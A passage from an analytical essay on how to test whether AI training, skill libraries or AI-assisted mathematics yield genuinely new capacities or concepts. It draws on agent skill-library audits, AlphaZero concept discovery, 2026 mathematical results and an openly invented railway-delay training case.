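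The other system, TroVE, solves word problems by writing Python programs. It makes 15 attempts at each problem. In five it works without its library of stored functions, in five it writes a new function, and in five it uses a stored one. It then chooses the most common answer. After 3,201 problems, its libraries held 15 functions. TroVE reused only two of them in correct solutions, three times in total. These two functions check whether a number is prime or a perfect square, and most programmers could write either in a minute.

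Exact matches would miss lemmas that the model had adapted, so *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) measured how much of each lemma one would have to delete or replace for it to appear in a solution. The lemmas in the model's prompt resembled its solution more closely than other lemmas LEGO-Prover had written, so the model was using them. But the paper found no such difference when it counted only lemmas that resembled solutions to two problems, which means that a typical lemma helped with only one.

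Other agents do reuse skills. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) traced each skill back to the task that produced it and found that an agent working in the image editor GIMP retrieved some skills for other tasks. The agent also kept rewriting some skills after repeated failures without ever solving the tasks they were for. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, proposes the rate of reuse as a measure of whether stored abilities build up over time. However, a high rate does not show that the skills help. In *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT 5.3 Codex used stored skills on 85 per cent of tasks, but it solved 46 per cent of tasks with the skill library and 52 per cent without it.

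### Taking the library away

To find out whether the skills help, a tester removes the library and changes as little else as possible. In their 2024 audit, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues replaced TroVE's five library-based attempts with attempts of the other two kinds, so it still made 15 in all. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects, for example from 25.8 to 29.0 per cent in number theory. For LEGO-Prover, they gave each problem its own library, so no lemma could pass from one problem to another. This version solved only one problem fewer than the full system, though the test had just 12 problems.

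The researchers credited TroVE's gains to *self-consistency* (choosing the most common of several answers) and LEGO-Prover's to *self-correction* (retrying steps that Isabelle has rejected). They also warned that the mathematics problems may have had too little in common, beyond what Python's standard functions already cover, for a library to help.

Zhao and colleagues avoided that difficulty by building 166 office and data tasks, grouped into 20 families whose tasks share a workflow. An agent starts each family with an empty library and revises it after every task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 118 tasks this way, compared with 104 without a library. Across all 11 models, however, the average gain was under 2 percentage points, and four models did worse. Mistakes in early skills also often carried over to later tasks.

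Opus's score fell to 51 per cent when the researchers simply gave it the full record of earlier tasks, so its gain was not due to a longer prompt. But only the agents with libraries received a description, after each task, of what was missing or wrong in their work. Some of what Opus stored therefore came from the checker and should count as an outside hint in the budget.

Agents that write skills without such feedback do much worse. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. But when three of the agents had to write their own skills before starting, they scored 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some never opened the files they had written, some put so much effort into writing them that too little was left for the task, and some followed instructions that were confidently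 worded but wrong.

A tester can also let the agent learn with a library and switch the library off only for the test. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on agents that practised simulated trading. The best method, SkillBoost, scored 1.6 points above an agent that stored nothing on new episodes of a familiar kind, and 0.5 points above it when the researchers changed how the market data looked or how the other traders behaved. Switching off SkillBoost's library lowered its score by 1.2 points, so the stored skills mattered. Another method, SkillOpt, showed the narrow gains one would expect from a shortcut. It gained 0.8 points on familiar episodes but lost 0.3 on the changed ones, and over the whole test it did no worse without its library.

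### Matching the computing

Building and searching a library takes computing power that the agent could use for more attempts. In the 2025 study of LEGO-Prover, each attempt used 6 to 14 times as much computing power as one by a simpler system with no library. When both systems made 50 attempts with the model GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3 per cent and the simpler system 23.1 per cent. With only nine attempts, which used about as much computing power as the simpler system's 50, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8 per cent.

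Sesterhenn and colleagues found the same thing with TroVE. Its developers had reported 20 per cent accuracy, against 12 per cent for the same model without a library, but they had apparently given the model without a library far fewer attempts per problem. With the same 15 attempts as TroVE, that model reached 24 per cent. TroVE reached 25 per cent after Sesterhenn and colleagues fixed an error in how it chose its answers, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

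Some skill libraries do better than repeated attempts without them. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) describes an agent that built a library from 87 smartphone tasks and was then tested on 30 others. On the 16 tasks for which it retrieved a stored skill, it solved 12, while three attempts without skills solved 7. Sixteen tasks are not many, and half of the agent's overall gain came from tasks for which it found nothing in the library and wrote a new skill. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and simulated robots, reports one study in which repeated short attempts did as well as learning on easier tasks. It warns that a gain measured without such a comparison may come from more tries rather than from anything the agent has retained.

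### Swapping in another library

If a second agent benefits from the first agent's library, the useful information must be in the files. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes giving one agent's skills, unmodified, to a different agent. Lin and colleagues gave three smaller models skills written by a large model, Qwen3.8-Max, and compared the result with fine-tuning the smaller models on the large model's work. With the better of two skill-writing methods, the skills helped about as much as fine-tuning on these tasks. The three models gained 0.27, 0.03 and 1.96 points from the skills, compared with 0.14, 0.11 and 2.19 from fine-tuning.

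The value of a skill library also depends on what the model receiving it can already do. In one test that *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* covers, acting only through stored skills raised one model's success rate on 100 robot tasks from 11 to 63 per cent but lowered a stronger model's from 92 to 61 per cent.

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to identify which parts of a skill are new to a model. They gave the model a one-sentence topic and had it write ten skills without seeing the expert's version. They then checked which items in the expert's version appeared in none of the ten. The model would rarely supply these items by itself.

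One experiment tested whether expert skills depend on items that models don't write themselves. Six models rewrote expert skills 30 times in a row with no feedback. They kept 84 per cent of the items that appeared in all ten of their own skills, but only 23 per cent of those that appeared in none. Average success on SkillsBench tasks fell from 40.2 to 25.7 per cent. Restoring the lost items that the models had never written themselves raised it to 34.5 per cent, while restoring the other lost items raised it to only 30.1 per cent.

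Most of an expert skill's value therefore seems to come from the parts the model would not have written. This doesn't show that the model lacked that knowledge, since ten samples can miss things and a one-sentence topic may not prompt the model to write everything it knows. Guo and colleagues also raised success by 4.8 points just by marking the unusual items in the original document and asking the agent to follow them closely. The same sampling check would work on a library that an agent had built from experience, where anything the agent could have written before the experience is not new knowledge.

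### Skills that depend on earlier skills

Like chunks, skills can build on one another. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), which describes an agent that works on websites, measures this with a skill's *depth*:

> depth = 1 + the greatest depth among the skills it calls.

A skill that uses only basic actions, such as clicking and typing, has a depth of 1. A skill for booking flights has a depth of 2 if it calls two skills of depth 1, one that searches dates and another that fills in passenger details. *SCAFFOLD* limits each skill to 30 lines. At a depth of 2, each of those lines could call another 30-line skill, so the skill could carry out 900 lines.

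Depth shows only that later skills use earlier ones. The agent might have managed without the earlier skills by writing the same steps out in full. *SkillCraft* (2026) makes a more useful comparison between agents with no skills, agents whose skills can call only basic tools, and agents whose skills can also call one another. If the third kind solves more tasks on the same budget, building on earlier skills has extended what it can do.

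To test whether early skills also affect later learning, a tester could delete them halfway through, give the agent the same later experience, and see whether it still acquires the later skills. If it does not, the early skills had changed what it could learn. Practice with colour patterns had this effect on the model that Sun and colleagues trained to build factories.

### Can notes replace training?

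The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that no amount of stored text can substitute for changing a model's weights. He distinguishes keeping track of information from gaining knowledge, by which he means new ways of thinking about the world. He argues that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old replace the expert that the same person could become after 20 years of work. If a model with fixed weights were given a textbook on a wholly unfamiliar field of science in its prompt, he expects that it could not understand the field, criticise it or build on it.

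Part of Byrnes's argument is about what a network with fixed weights can compute. Suppose a language model learns to copy the moves of a game-playing program as that program improves from random play to expertise. The program improves by changing its own weights millions of times. Once the language model's weights are frozen, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes through its internal activity alone. Byrnes accepts that it might imitate a few of the changes, but he doesn't think it could imitate millions.

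This is a good reason to doubt that a frozen network can imitate a long course of learning. It applies less to an agent with a library, which does not have to hold everything in its internal activity. The agent can store a tested program or a proved theorem and reuse it without working it out again. It is still unclear whether the model can understand stored ideas that are foreign to it.

One critic replied that a system that keeps recording facts and using them is learning, whether or not its weights change, and that its database might one day hold the practical content of a thousand unwritten textbooks. Byrnes did not mind if people called that learning, but said he meant a different kind. They disagree here mainly about the word "learning". In Dietterich's terms, the database gives the system new knowledge, but Byrnes doubts that it can add new representational capacity.

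Another critic pointed to methods that write documents into weights, such as Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI presented in February 2026. Teaching a model a document normally takes many steps of training. Doc-to-LoRA instead uses a second network that reads the document and immediately produces a small adjustment to the model's weights, as an estimate of what training would have done. The model can then use the content when the document is no longer in its prompt. Byrnes replied that this did not qualify either. It overcomes the limit on prompt length, but if the adjustment preserves only what the model understood when it read the document, it cannot add any understanding the model didn't get from reading.

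The evidence so far is thin on both sides. Lin and colleagues' smaller models gained about as much from text as from fine-tuning, but trading was not new to them. Lepori and colleagues' results fit Byrnes's view better. The models they studied formed a map of a grid from the prompt, but often failed to use it for a slightly different task.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

Researchers could train a model on text from which they had removed an entire science, then give copies of the model a textbook on it in different ways:

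1. The first copy has the book in its prompt.
2. The second has the book in a searchable library and adds its own notes and programs as it works through exercises.
3. The third has the book written into its weights by a method like Doc-to-LoRA.
4. The fourth goes through ordinary training on the book and on its own attempts at the exercises.

The last three copies would get the same exercises, feedback and computing power. The researchers would first sample the model many times, as Guo and colleagues did, to check that it could not produce the missing ideas without the book. They would then test whether each copy could solve standard problems, find errors planted in the book, and derive results that the book left out. Some of these results should need only one of the new concepts, and others a long chain of them.

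If Byrnes is right, the first three copies may solve the standard problems but should fall further behind the fourth as the chains get longer. If his critics are right, the second copy should keep up with the fourth, because it can store each result and build on it. Failure by all four would not settle the question, since the model might be too weak for the subject. Inventing a science would be cheaper than removing one, but the invented science might resemble something the model already knew. Success would then show only that the model had translated the new terms into old ones.

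The textbook tests only whether a model can learn a science that somebody has already worked out and described. Byrnes also doubts that models with fixed weights could create new sciences if they were sealed off from the world for a century. To test that, the researchers would have to withhold the book and give the copies only the observations and problems from which people first developed the science.

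## Judging claims that an AI found a concept people lacked

An AI system that developed a science from observations alone might only rediscover what people already know. Before we credit it with a concept people lacked, we have to compare what it can do with what people could already do, as well as with what it could do earlier.

The kind of thing the system found also matters. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before gives a *new result* but takes no new ideas. A *new combination* solves a problem by joining methods that people already had, perhaps in different fields. A *new concept* lets people draw a distinction they could not draw before, as Joseph Black's separation of heat from temperature did.

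New combinations and new concepts can be hard to tell apart, because people can build a concept from old parts, as in Rule and Piantadosi's five-symbol mind. A practical sign that a combination has become a concept is that people start to use it as a unit, recognising it in unfamiliar cases and applying it to other problems.

The comparison also depends on which people we mean and how much time and other resources they have. Experts in one field may all know an idea that nobody in the next field has heard of. A discovery that a dozen experts would have made in a month was easier for people to reach than one they would have missed for decades.

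### Human concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to find when and where human chess concepts appeared in its network. None were there at the start, but many emerged during training, so the network had gained concepts that people already had.

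Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. Their test is the fullest so far because they extracted candidate concepts, checked them for novelty and tried to teach them to people.

Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since the stronger version might have learned something recently. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For each position, they recorded the network's activity along the continuation it chose and along some that it rejected. They then looked for a candidate concept, meaning a direction in that activity that was stronger throughout the chosen continuation than in the rejected ones and that used as few of the network's units as possible.

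Many candidates would be useless or apply to only one position, so the researchers tested whether they could teach each one to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the rest. Training on a useful concept should improve the student's play more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

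The novelty test compared AlphaZero's own games with those of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through the network and found the main directions in which its activity varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction, v, from k of the directions for human games, and again from k of those for AlphaZero's games. If h and a are the closest approximations they could build, then

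> novelty = ‖v − h‖² − ‖v − a‖².

If the human directions leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the novelty score is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the candidates that had passed the earlier test, so about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both.

The score shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, but not that grandmasters lack the concept. A player may understand an idea and avoid it because it is too risky to calculate at the board. The comparison also takes place inside AlphaZero's network, so it measures how AlphaZero represents human games, not how people think about them.

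### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

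| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The improvement could have a simpler cause than new concepts. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster may just start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this experienced are less likely to be affected. They controlled for something similar in the student network by also training it on random positions, but had no such comparison for the grandmasters. A larger study could have some players learn from AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, or teach one concept and test another. With four players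 and four puzzles per concept in each phase, a few unusually easy puzzles could also change the result.

One of the concepts shows why novelty is hard to judge. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king's position, then retreated the bishop to the same square. That weakness later let AlphaZero give up its queen for less valuable pieces and a lasting advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrifices, so each plan looks like a new combination of familiar ideas. But AlphaZero's network groups the two positions together, and Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what they have in common. If that grouping is useful, it may be a distinction that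 people don't draw.

The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. But a player can find a good move without being able to tell which positions involve the concept. To test whether the grandmaster had learned that distinction, the researchers could have mixed in positions from other concepts and asked which ones belonged with the examples.

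### Points at distance one

In mathematics, experts can compare an AI system's idea with the published literature, and in 2026 they had several famous results to examine. The first was about a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946: if you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős used a square grid, scaled so that one very common distance becomes 1. The number of pairs is then about

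> n^(1 + c/log log n),

where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive number. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements that do.

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplified the proof and examined where its ideas came from. The points of Erdős's grid are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists also study larger systems, in which each number is a combination of more than two basic numbers, and they call the count of basic numbers the system's *degree*. The numbers in such a system form a grid in a space of many dimensions, and one can project part of that grid onto the plane.

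Erdős kept one system and took ever larger pieces of it. The AI kept the size limit fixed and moved through systems of ever higher degree. If the degree is 2f, the number of points is at most A^f and the number of pairs one unit apart is at least about B^f, where A and B stay the same as f grows. The proof makes B larger than A. The number of pairs is then at least about n to the power

> log B / log A,

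which stays above 1 by a fixed amount. If A were 100 and B were 110, the exponent would be about 1.02. In the nine mathematicians' version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38, but that is enough to disprove the conjecture.

Much of this was already in the literature. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build suitable sequences of number systems, and other mathematicians had used them to design codes and pack spheres. The method for producing many numbers of length 1 resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. The new step was to let the degree grow in this problem.

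That step was harder to find than it may sound. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that the most natural extension of Erdős's method to any other fixed system gives the same bound, so nothing suggests that changing systems will help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from systems of limited degree. He had considered letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary" because so many quantities change at once.

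Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they spent studying the AI's solution. Nobody ran that experiment, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. But if Wood is right, number theorists as a group could have found the result, though few of them had any reason to look. By the standards set out above, the AI found a new combination with one original step, which the experts could state in terms they already had.

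### Measuring originality in hints

Tim Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

> 2^k + t.

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities, so ten bits of hints would save up to 1,024 attempts. Like Rule and Piantadosi's measure, this measure counts the information someone was missing, but it also includes the time needed to use it.

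For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. In a book of standard hints, that might take one bit. Gowers thinks it should count for more, because most experts believed the conjecture. If they gave a counterexample a 5 per cent chance, for instance, the hint would be worth log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. The next hints would be to generalise Erdős's grid and then to try systems of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the full set would be fairly short. He expects Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 proof about distinct distances would need a longer set, because it brought in several surprising ideas.

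These are guesses, as Gowers says, and nobody has measured the length of either set of hints. Testers could measure them by giving the hints one at a time to mathematicians who don't know the proof. A large number of bits would still not guarantee a new concept, since a long chain of ordinary steps can also need many hints.

### A counterexample that arrived without an explanation

The Jacobian conjecture says that if a map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another, and never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, then it can be reversed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks a counterexample that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in July 2026. According to the announcement, Akhil Mathew prompted the question, and work by the AI system Claude Fable led to the map.

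The map sends three different points to the same point. Anyone can check this quickly, but the formula gives no indication of why the map works. For the conjecture's condition to hold, about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, which a random search would almost never achieve.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao rebuilt the map from a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Suppose the product is (z − 1)(z − 2)(z − 3). The linear factor could have been any of the three, so three pairs give the same product, and the multiplication cannot be reversed. But if we know the linear factor was close to z − 1, only one pair is possible. Neighbouring pairs therefore give different products, as long as the linear and quadratic factors share no root and we fix their scaling.

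This gives a map with the right behaviour on a curved four-dimensional space. Tao then takes a three-dimensional slice of that space. The slice has to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He proves by calculation that one kind of slice meets this requirement, but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

Tao's ingredients are standard algebra, so people could express the counterexample in concepts they already had. But his account came afterwards and doesn't explain how Fable found the map. A new concept might be useful for the unexplained step if it showed why that slice works and predicted others like it. The slice could also work by coincidence. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried a different explanation. They showed that some simple properties account for which terms appear in the map, but they didn't explain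 its coefficients.

### A faster algorithm and a much longer proof

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has n statements that may be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether the conditions can all be met at once. The hypothesis is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so each added statement multiplies the time by at least a fixed factor.

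OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation in October 2026. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that the new algorithm's running time is roughly

> 2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. The exponent per statement now falls towards zero, though very slowly. With natural logarithms and C set to 1, it is 0.71 for a million statements and 0.36 for 10^100. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

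Fortnow focuses on what the algorithm can do, not where its ideas came from, but he reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, Cook (2026) described a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Experts evidently had the background to absorb the central idea quickly. The idea could still be new, because people can also learn a new concept quickly when it is explained well. A better test would be whether the idea now helps with problems unrelated to 3-SAT.

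The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, is a more promising place to look for a new concept. Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that Alpöge announced he had proved it with the help of Anthropic's Claude, and released about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. His argument depends on *multiplicity*, the number of times a function equals zero at a point. For example, (x − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 1. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude built a substitute by chaining many copies of a known construction, the theta lift. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X links for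 a sum over the numbers up to X.

Stepanov's method and the theta lift were both known, so this is at least a new combination. The substitute for multiplicity will have a good claim to be a new concept if mathematicians start using it in other problems. Two weeks after the announcement, it is too early to tell whether they will. Alpöge and Claude would share any credit, since Alpöge chose the approach and guided the work towards the right setting.

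### What sceptics and enthusiasts got right

In May, Gowers misheard the news and thought the AI had proved Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. He suggested that AI might have an advantage only in certain styles of problem, though he bet that its progress would continue.

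The idea that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples is out of date. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) reported that OpenAI had released solutions to 372 major open problems in October, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

A more careful sceptic might say that AI systems only recombine what people have written, and the unit distance result fits that description fairly well. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians, points out that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. His colleague Arul Shankar nevertheless concluded that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom is judging the tools and Shankar the ideas. It can take great ingenuity to see that two old methods belong together, and much of the human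 mathematics that people admire also recombines existing work.

According to Shankar, the model's written reasoning moved rapidly through a huge range of ideas, mostly looking for counterexamples, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. This looks like a broad search guided by good judgement, with no sign of a concept that the model couldn't put into ordinary mathematical language. However, the written reasoning may leave out part of what the network computed.

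Enthusiasts can also be misled by seeing only the successes. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's system solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given, so it must have attempted more than 3,700. Someone who looked only at the 372 solutions would badly overestimate its chance of solving a problem chosen in advance. Wood says that the AI's paper on unit distances did not properly cite closely related earlier work. Readers who rely on the reference list may mistake an old idea for a new one, so the judges need to include people who know the neighbouring fields.

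Yates compares the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to "move 37", a surprising and very strong move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The comparison is fair as a measure of achievement, but neither a brilliant move nor the proof of a famous theorem necessarily comes from a concept that people lacked.

### Models that have read only old text

A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text written before anyone had a particular concept, then see whether the model finds it. The testers would already know the concept, so they could recognise success. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and worked on both AlphaZero studies, has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

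To run such a test, researchers would:

1. Choose a concept with a well-documented origin, and a date before anyone had it.
2. Train a model from scratch on text from before that date.
3. Check that it knows nothing about later events and doesn't use later terms.
4. Give it the observations that puzzled scientists at the time, within a stated budget.
5. Add hints one at a time until it succeeds, and see whether it can then apply the concept to new cases.

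The cutoff date matters because a model trained on text up to 1911 could read an important part of the answer. By then Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. An earlier date would make success more impressive, but it would also remove evidence and mathematics that Einstein used.

Later knowledge can get into a model's training data in several ways. A scanned book from 1890 may have an introduction from 1950, and a library catalogue may give a reprint the date of the original. Developers often teach a model to answer questions by training it on conversations that a modern model wrote, which could pass on modern ideas. Even a collection with every date correct is biased, because libraries are more likely to keep and digitise works that later generations found important.

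The testers can leak information too. If they ask about the orbit of Mercury, which Newton's theory did not quite explain, they reveal which of the many puzzles of 1911 is worth pursuing. Gowers's first hint was valuable for the same reason. The testers could control for this by mixing the crucial observations with others that turned out to have mundane explanations, such as faulty measurements.

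The early historical models are too weak to provide much evidence. Ranke-4B, announced in 2025, is a family of models that researchers in Zurich and Cologne built for studying the past. Each has only 4 billion weights and was trained on text up to a cutoff date between 1913 and 1946. If a model that small failed to discover relativity, the most likely reason would be that it couldn't follow the physics of its time. Before treating that failure as evidence, researchers would have to show that the model can solve ordinary problems from a textbook of the period. Larger models need more text, and far less survives from before 1911 than from the internet age.

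The discoveries of 2026 give researchers another way to run the test. No text from before May 2026 contains the unit distance counterexample, so any model whose training ended before then is a capable historical model for that problem. OpenAI's internal model has already passed without hints. Researchers could give the same problem to weaker models from before that date and count how many of Gowers's hints each one needs. They could do the same with the Jacobian counterexample and the substitute for multiplicity in the Riemann proof, as long as they keep copies of models trained before those discoveries.

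## Combining the tests into a verdict

Each of these tests can mislead a tester who relies on it alone, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

| Test | What it measures | Expected from a compiled shortcut | Expected from new capacity | Most common false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Whether the base model reaches the same results within the budget | It does, with more attempts or a better prompt | It still fails on new attempts | A bad prompt or answer format looks like a missing ability |
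| Shifted inputs | Whether the gain survives on unusual inputs | The score falls, but working step by step still succeeds | The score holds | The new inputs are harder for any method |
| Recombination | Whether the model can use its skills in new combinations | It handles only practised combinations | It handles new combinations and longer chains | The base model could already combine the skills |
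| Changed rule or goal | Whether the model can drop a practised response | The old response persists, though the model can work out the new one slowly | The model adapts | The model misunderstood the change |
| Later learning | What the model can learn from a few more examples | It learns much as the base model does | It learns from examples that taught the base model nothing | Fast learning reveals an old ability and looks like a new one |
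| Size of update | How much training had to change | A tiny update recovers the gain | The gain needs a larger update | A large change reflects only a new writing style |
| Feature comparison | Whether the model uses a feature that the base model lacked | Old features grow stronger or weaker | Removing a new feature undoes the gain | The method lists an old feature as new |
| Removing an agent's library | Whether stored skills cause the gain | The agent reaches the same results with more computing | It fails even with the same computing as before | Extra attempts get credited to the library |

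The expected results are only tendencies. A good shortcut can survive unusual inputs, for example, and a small update can create a new distinction.

### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer uses RLVR to train a small language model to predict how delays spread through a railway. In each problem, the model is given a timetable and one late train, and must predict when another train will arrive. On 200 new problems, the model's score with one attempt rises from 12 to 61 per cent. The tester allows up to 1,280 attempts per problem, each with up to 16,000 tokens and no tools or hints.

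The tester starts with the baseline and uses separate practice problems to choose one of 20 openings. This opening raises the base model's score from 12 to 27 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, both models solve 144 problems, only the trained model solves 40, only the base model solves 6, and neither solves 10. The tester then gives both models 1,024 new attempts at each of the 46 problems that only one of them solved. The base model finds valid solutions to 14 of the 40 it had missed, and the trained model finds valid solutions to all 6 it had missed. The base model has now failed each of the other 26 problems 1,280 times, while the trained model solves them on 40 per cent of its new attempts.

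These 26 problems contribute only about 5 of the 49 points gained, because 26 × 0.40 is 10.4 correct answers out of 200. A better opening accounts for 15 points. The other 29 come from greater reliability on problems the base model could already solve.

The tester next shifts the inputs by using delays of one to two hours, because no train in the training problems was more than 20 minutes late. The trained model's score falls from 61 to 54 per cent, and the base model's score with the best opening falls from 27 to 24 per cent. Both models keep nearly nine tenths of their scores, so long delays seem to make the problems slightly harder for both. If the trained model had relied on a shortcut that worked only for short delays, its score would have fallen much further.

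To test recombination, the tester uses problems in which a late train both holds up a connection and blocks a platform. Training included each complication but never the two together. The trained model solves 80 per cent of problems with either complication alone, so we would expect it to solve about 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) of problems with both. It solves 58 per cent. The base model, with the best opening, solves 40 per cent of problems with either complication alone, so we would expect 16 per cent on problems with both, but it solves only 5 per cent. Training has therefore improved the model's ability to combine the skills as well as the separate skills. In *ATOM-Bench* (2026), by contrast, one robot-control model scored 83 per cent on single skills but completed only 16 per cent of tasks that combined them.

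To measure how large an update the gain requires, the tester repeats the training with only 200 adjustable numbers, which hold 3,200 bits. The resulting model scores 47 per cent, recovering 35 of the 49 points gained by full training. But it solves the 26 difficult problems on only 3 per cent of its attempts, compared with 40 per cent after full training. Most of the gain therefore required only a small update, though the 26 problems seem to have needed a larger one.

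Finally, the tester uses a crosscoder to compare the two models' features and finds one that is active when a timetable has enough spare minutes to absorb a delay. Latent scaling gives a ratio of 0.08, so the base model's activity contains almost no trace of this feature. Removing it lowers the trained model's success on the 26 problems from 40 to 6 per cent, but only from 64 to 62 per cent on the other 174. Removing other features of similar strength makes almost no difference.

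The tester should judge the parts of the gain separately. About 44 of the 49 points come from using existing abilities more reliably. The model can now solve the 26 problems within the budget, probably by drawing a new distinction between delays that the timetable absorbs and delays that it passes on. To confirm this, the tester could give both models pairs of timetables that differ only in their spare minutes.

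Suppose instead that the base model's new attempts solve 39 of the 40 problems rather than 14, and the latent-scaling ratio is 0.9 rather than 0.08. The trained model still does just as well on long delays and combined problems, but the base model could already reach nearly all the same results and already represented spare minutes. The verdict would then be that the whole gain is a compiled shortcut, which replaces hundreds of attempts with one or two.

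### Counting the same evidence twice

Several tests that agree are strong evidence only if they would not all go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a tester starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a capacity is new rather than a compiled shortcut. The base model then fails the baseline test, which the tester thinks had an 80 per cent chance of happening if the capacity is new and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. The failure is four times as likely if the capacity is new, so the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. The base model also fails the recombination test. If the tester treats this as an independent result with the same chances, the odds become 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent.

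But suppose that a base model which already had the ability would fail the first test only because it wrote its answers in the wrong format. It would then fail the second test for the same reason. Once the base model has failed the first test, the tester should expect it to fail the second whether or not the capacity is new. The odds stay at 4 to 1, because, as *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) explains, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses does not change their odds. In general, for two results A and B,

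> new odds = old odds × P(A if new) / P(A if old) × P(B if new, given A) / P(B if old, given A),

where "new" and "old" refer to the capacity. The words "given A" are easy to forget. If the second result were 1.5 times as likely under new capacity once the tester knew the first, the odds would be 6 to 1, or 86 per cent.

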